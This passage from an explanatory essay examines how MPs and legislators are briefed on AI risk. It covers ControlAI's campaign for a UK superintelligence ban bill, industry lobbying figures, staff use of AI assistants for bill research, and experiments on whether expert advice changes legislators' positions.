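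García Martínez keeps the explanation simple so that members can repeat it to constituents. She advises campaigners to say when a question is outside their expertise and never to change their message to suit a party.

Starting a briefing with other people's signatures is more honest than pretending to be an expert. But the scientists and executives who signed the earlier statement agreed only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and several of them run companies that are trying to build superintelligence. An MP who signed ControlAI's statement because Sam Altman had signed the earlier one would still need a separate reason to ban the work Altman's company is doing.

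### From signatures to a bill

At first about one in three members signed, and the rate later rose to almost half. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 supporters, but 32 of them sat in devolved legislatures and could not vote on Sobel's bill.

The meetings worked much better than mass emails. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates produced five to ten signatures, or at most one per 1,000 emails.

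The same post ranks the campaign among the fastest of its kind in recent British history. The post discloses that its writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that they let ControlAI comment on a draft. By the post's own figures, ControlAI recruited MPs more slowly than the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership. The People's Pledge recruited 87 MPs in about a year from 2011, while ControlAI recruited roughly half as many in 16 months. The comparison is a little unfair to ControlAI, because every MP already had an opinion on Europe and few had one on superintelligence.

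ControlAI's statement calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" but does not mention a ban. García Martínez writes that as members learned more, the conversations moved on to prohibiting superintelligence. ControlAI then drafted the ban bill, and one of the group's supporters introduced it. A member could therefore learn about the danger, the solution and the bill's text from the same three or so advisers.

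It is acceptable for an outside group to draft a private member's bill, since backbenchers have little help with drafting, but somebody else should check the draft. A member who relied on ControlAI might not have learned that the bill's immunity for whistleblowers doesn't cover its most serious offences.

The group has started to do the same in the United States. In about nine months, it briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices, with the equivalent of little more than one full-time adviser.

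### What the companies spend

AI companies have far more people for this work. In 2024 Amazon employed 126 federal lobbyists, Alphabet 90, Meta 65 and OpenAI 18, according to figures that García Martínez quotes from another advocate of AI regulation. Not all 299 worked on AI, since Amazon also lobbies on taxes and deliveries. Spending has since grown, and in 2025 Meta reported about $26 million in federal lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each.

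Technology companies and investors prepared to spend even more on elections, up to $200 million through two political groups before the 2026 midterms, to unseat politicians they considered too hostile to AI. But Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

Britain publishes less about lobbying money, but ministers must disclose their meetings. lgonza counted 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between October 2024 and December 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings, while all the organisations outside the industry had 28 combined.

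Ministers have good reasons to meet companies that build the technology and employ people in Britain. The figures also compare different things, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and the companies concentrated on ministers. Nobody can make a fairer comparison that includes backbenchers, because MPs do not have to publish their meetings. Several MPs and their staff told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, so the companies have not ignored backbenchers.

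### Claims that an MP can't check

A company might tell an MP that its safeguards work and that a ban would send jobs abroad, while ControlAI might tell her that nobody can develop superintelligence safely. The company's claim about safeguards depends on tests that it may not have published. ControlAI is making a prediction about a technology that does not exist, and experts disagree about it. The MP could therefore end up badly misinformed even if both groups are honest.

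The companies have the larger financial interest, since Sobel's bill could stop their most valuable work. But ControlAI's staff also have a cause to promote and donors to satisfy. It would be a mistake for an MP to trust ControlAI just because it is smaller, or Google just because it employs brilliant engineers.

Members with relevant expertise can help their colleagues but may also have outside interests. Lord Clement-Jones, who helps lead Parliament's informal cross-party group on AI, told the Lords that he was a consultant on AI regulation for the law firm DLA Piper (Clement-Jones, 2026, *Superintelligent AI*). Parliament's rules require him to declare that in a debate, but a company or campaign group does not have to make a similar declaration when it briefs an MP in private.

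An MP with limited time could ask both sides to put their main claims in writing, with sources. Parliament's own researchers could then check the claims without studying the whole subject. She could also invite both sides to the same meeting, where each would have a strong incentive to point out what the other missed.

### Asking an AI model instead

Some staff already use AI models for research, and legislatures have gradually allowed it. In June 2023 the US House approved only a paid version of ChatGPT, for experiments with non-sensitive information. The House banned Microsoft's Copilot from its computers in March 2024 over concerns about data leaks, but in September 2025 its leaders announced that up to 6,000 staff would get Copilot.

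The parliamentarians García Martínez had met by May 2025 mostly used chatbots for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. Much less is publicly known about how often staff use chatbots to analyse bills.

A good AI model could be very useful to an MP with one researcher. It could check every cross-reference in ControlAI's draft against the clause it refers to and find, probably in minutes, that the penalty for ignoring safety precautions is missing. The researcher could then confirm the mistake by reading two clauses. She could also ask the model for the best arguments against a lobbyist's claims before meeting the lobbyist.

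The companies that sell the best AI models are the ones the ban bills would restrict. They also have reason to make their products attractive to legislators. In August 2025, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the US government for $1. Even if no company slants its model's answers about AI regulation, a legislator cannot easily verify this. Asking a rival company's model would catch some mistakes, but the rival has much the same interest in the bill.

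Offices that let their research skills decline would also struggle without the models. A British office might lose access to an American model because of a decision in Washington, as the AI Security Institute nearly lost its access to test new ones. It would be safer to keep using Parliament's library and POST for important questions, and to have a person check any model output that a member plans to repeat in a debate.

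## Whether expert advice changes what legislators do

Suppose Parliament's researchers tell an MP that the whistleblower immunity in ControlAI's draft does not cover the most serious offences. She might vote against the bill because of that, or propose an amendment to fix the mistake. If she already opposed the bill, she might just quote the researchers in a speech. An advisory office could count all of these as influence, but in the last case she would have voted the same way without the advice.

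Experiments show that advice can change the wording of bills and sometimes legislators' positions. There is little evidence that it changes votes.

### Changing the text of a bill

The first randomised trial of expert advice in the US Congress took place in 2019. Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups, as they report in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*. In one group, a trained adviser asked each office what it needed to know about child and family policy, then introduced it to a team of researchers who could write briefs, testify or comment on draft bills. The other offices got only publicly available research material.

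Over the next six months, the 96 offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which contained language about research. Offices that worked with researchers were no more likely than the others to introduce a bill on children and families, but 23% more of them introduced one with language about research. The two groups had not differed in the six months before the trial.

Bills counted whether they cited a study or merely called for one, so the result does not show that the bills were any better. It also does not show that any of them passed. In a survey, staff who had worked with researchers valued research 7% more as a way of understanding issues, but did not value it more for directly shaping policy or for defending and attacking existing proposals.

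Demand for this kind of help seems high. In an earlier pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for help such as briefs, speakers and analysis, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. A similar programme for AI would have to find enough researchers who do not work for AI companies or campaign groups.

### Changing a legislator's position

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) describes an experiment that gave randomly chosen members of a state legislature research on pending bills. The research made them 60% more likely to cosponsor a bill (publicly add their name to it). This was a rise of only about 5 percentage points, because few members cosponsor any given bill. Cosponsoring is a public commitment, but it is not a vote for the bill.

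Zelizer met with about 75 legislators, and support also spread to colleagues who shared an office with them, according to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. So an adviser may not need to brief every legislator.

The effect of advice can depend on who gives it. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) reports a 2016 experiment in the same legislature, involving 16 bills to help veterans. A disabled veteran who campaigned on the subject briefed some members in person, and a member of the legislature's staff gave others the same information. The veteran's briefings had no detectable effect. The staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by more than 10 percentage points, or about 4 after the researchers adjusted for differences between the bills.

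In three more experiments, lobbyists for colleges in another state emailed information to legislators and asked them to tweet their support. The information made no detectable difference. In the last experiment nobody tweeted, so the request may have been unappealing.

These results favour in-house advisers over both ControlAI and the AI companies, but the in-person comparison involved only one campaigner and one staffer. The staffer seems to have been Zelizer himself, who may be unusually good at explaining bills. Between a third and a half of the members ControlAI briefed signed its statement, which might suggest that campaigners can persuade legislators too. But there was no control group, and members who accept a meeting about AI risk may already be worried about it.

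If a briefing moved 4 in every 100 MPs, briefing the whole House of Commons would win over 26. That would help with a closure motion, which needs 100 votes in favour. But cosponsoring a bill for veterans is much easier than supporting a ban that your own government opposes.

### Brazilian mayors and tax letters

The best evidence that research can change policy, as well as opinions, comes from local government. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors who were due to attend a convention. The researchers invited about half the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came.

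The researchers checked 15 to 24 months later whether each municipality was sending such letters. Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32% were. Attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points. The invitation raised it by only about 4 points, because most invited mayors did not attend.

Reminder letters are cheap and simple, and a mayor has considerable power to introduce them, but an MP who became convinced that superintelligence was dangerous would still need hundreds of colleagues to agree. Some mayors may also have acted because the session reminded them about unpaid taxes, not because of the research.

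In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials could give up lottery tickets to see the results of a study on programmes for young children. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. They put more weight on large studies than on small ones, and the researchers found little sign that the officials resisted unexpected results. But about a quarter did not change their estimates.

### Evidence that politicians don't want to hear

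Danish politicians did much worse on a subject about which many had strong views. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) surveyed 954 local councillors and asked some of them which of two fictitious schools performed better. One school had 47 satisfied parents and 9 dissatisfied, and the other had 107 satisfied and 32 dissatisfied. The first is better, because 84% of its parents are satisfied, compared with 77% at the second. But it is easy to get the answer wrong, because the second has more satisfied parents in total.

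When the researchers called the schools A and B, about three-quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. Other councillors saw the same numbers with one school labelled public and the other private. A similar test used road maintenance companies. Among councillors with the strongest views on public services, 84% to 98% answered correctly when the correct answer fitted those views, but only 38% to 61% did when it didn't, which is roughly what they would have scored by guessing.

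Giving the councillors more evidence did not narrow their disagreement. In another test, they compared two rehabilitation services using one, three or five sets of figures, all pointing the same way. When the private service was better, the gap between the shares of its strongest supporters and opponents who identified it as better grew from 28 percentage points with one set to 50 with five. This was mainly because councillors who liked the correct answer became more likely to find it. The pattern was similar when the public service was better, but that result was not statistically significant.

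The figures were invented and the answers had no consequences, so councillors might take more care over a real decision. Ordinary Danes showed about the same bias. *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, a later study of Danish local politicians, tested whether people would be less biased if they had to justify their answers. Politicians resisted this correction more than the public did.

American studies have been more encouraging. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) presented state and local officials with established expert findings on three policy debates. The officials' views moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party. In *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, Hicks, Bondi and colleagues found the published results almost perfectly replicable.

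Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, written by the researchers themselves, describes a newer experiment that tested how 232 local officials responded to strong and weak evidence about policies such as rent control and cash payments to people on low incomes. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. The researchers drew on a database of more than 15,000 officials, so those who replied may have been unusually interested in research.

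The Danish and American results may be compatible. The American officials read what experts had concluded, while the Danish councillors had to work out the answer from a table. If that explains the difference, an adviser on AI should tell MPs the conclusion and how certain it is before showing them the test scores, rather than leave them to interpret the scores themselves.

Better information will not necessarily produce agreement. Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021) found in *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* that American officials knew the facts better than the public did, but were just as divided by party over what the facts were.

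### What gets legislators' attention on AI

Experiments on AI policy are much rarer. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices received expert information about AI and others a story, such as the wrongful arrest of a man after a facial recognition error. A control group received only a description of the think tank. Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better.

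Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. The experiment therefore measured attention, and nobody knows whether it affected any votes. It also took place a year before ChatGPT came out, when legislators heard much less about AI.

Legislatures with more staff and money responded more. In a later article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) called this a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most. More encouragingly, legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were also more likely to respond.

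The story of the July break-in at Hugging Face probably got more legislators interested in AI than any chart of time horizons. But it does not show which law would have prevented the break-in, so legislators also need advice on that.

Expert advice may be more useful before the parties take firm positions. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They note that early American policymaking on AI looked bipartisan and ask whether that will last. If a ban becomes a test of party loyalty, legislators may interpret evidence about it to fit views they already hold, as the Danish councillors did with figures on public and private schools.

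### Citing research for a view already held

Experiments can isolate the effect of a briefing, but they show little about how legislators usually use research. Kenny, Rose and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament*, surveyed or interviewed 157 people, including MPs, peers and staff, and followed two select committees and two bills. Twenty-five people said research supported scrutiny or informed policy, and 11 said it helped people form opinions. Ten described using it to back up a view, usually one already held, and three described using it to score political points. People may be reluctant to admit to the last two uses, so both are probably undercounted.

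An MP told Kenny and colleagues that researchers know their MP's view and "will try to find things that support it". Congress seems to work much the same way. In *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (2024), Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues studied science fellows and the staff they worked with, and found that Congress most often uses scientific information to support established positions.

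The two American parties also rely on different research. An analysis of policy documents from 1995 to 2021, reported by The Journalist's Resource, found very little overlap between the studies that Democratic and Republican committees cited. Democrats and Republicans at a hearing on the ban bill could therefore be well briefed but have read almost none of the same evidence.

Using research to win an argument can still give the House accurate information. One MP's researcher described the satisfaction of supplying correct figures after a member of another party had quoted wrong ones.

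Advice is more likely to influence legislators if it arrives early. Committee staff told Kenny and colleagues that research had the most influence at the start of an inquiry, when it could shape the questions for witnesses. They said more research seldom made a difference once the written evidence had been submitted.

### Do technology assessment offices make a difference?

Evaluations of these offices rarely show what legislators would have done without them, so it is hard to tell whether the advice changes what legislators do. POST's *Evaluating the use of evidence* describes the study by Kenny and colleagues as partly an evaluation of POST. But several of the study's authors had worked for POST, and interviews can show only that people found a briefing useful.

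UK Parliament's *Research impact in legislatures* suggests that researchers demonstrate their influence with citations, minutes of meetings and similarities between their wording and Parliament's. Similar wording is decent evidence that advice changed a report or a bill, though both may have copied a third source. A citation is weaker evidence, because a member may have cited the research to support a decision they had already made.

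The head of POST said the study's findings had helped shape POST's strategy, according to the University of Reading's *Expertise welcome in policy making but gaps between what academics are giving*. POST now has a unit that puts academics in touch with parliamentary staff.

POST could run a better test quite cheaply. It could send a new briefing on AI to half of all MPs, chosen at random, two weeks before the rest, and compare the questions and amendments each half submitted in the meantime. Some MPs would complain about having to wait, and some would get a copy from a colleague, but the results would still be more informative than another survey.

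### Advice on a ban when experts disagree

None of these experiments tested advice on whether to ban a technology. Most concerned social policy, and the researchers could often present a well-established result. Advisers could not do that on whether to ban superintelligence, because experts disagree about how dangerous it would be and when anyone could build it.

Experts could be much more definite about individual clauses. An engineer can explain that an inspector could count training operations but would need an agreed list to count "domains". A lawyer can confirm that the British draft sets no penalty for failing to take precautions. A supporter of the ban and a lobbyist for Google could accept both points, and Parliament could fix the clauses without settling anything else.

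Advisers can report the range of expert opinion on the size of the danger and explain why experts disagree. Averaging the estimates would be a mistake, because if half of the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other half put it close to zero, the average of about 10% would describe nobody's view. It would be more useful to ask both groups which test results would change their minds, and then find out whether the AI Security Institute could run those tests.

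Even if the experts agreed completely, MPs could still vote differently because they disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose all the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, and two MPs accept that estimate. One might support a ban because no regulator would approve an aircraft with those odds. The other might oppose it because a superintelligence could cure diseases that are killing her constituents now.

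Advice that sounds purely technical can also contain judgements about risk. Suppose inspectors could find nine out of ten secret AI projects. An adviser might reasonably call the ban enforceable, since few laws catch so many offenders. But if a single superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, missing one in ten might be too many. The adviser should tell MPs how many projects inspectors would probably miss, and let them decide whether that is good enough.
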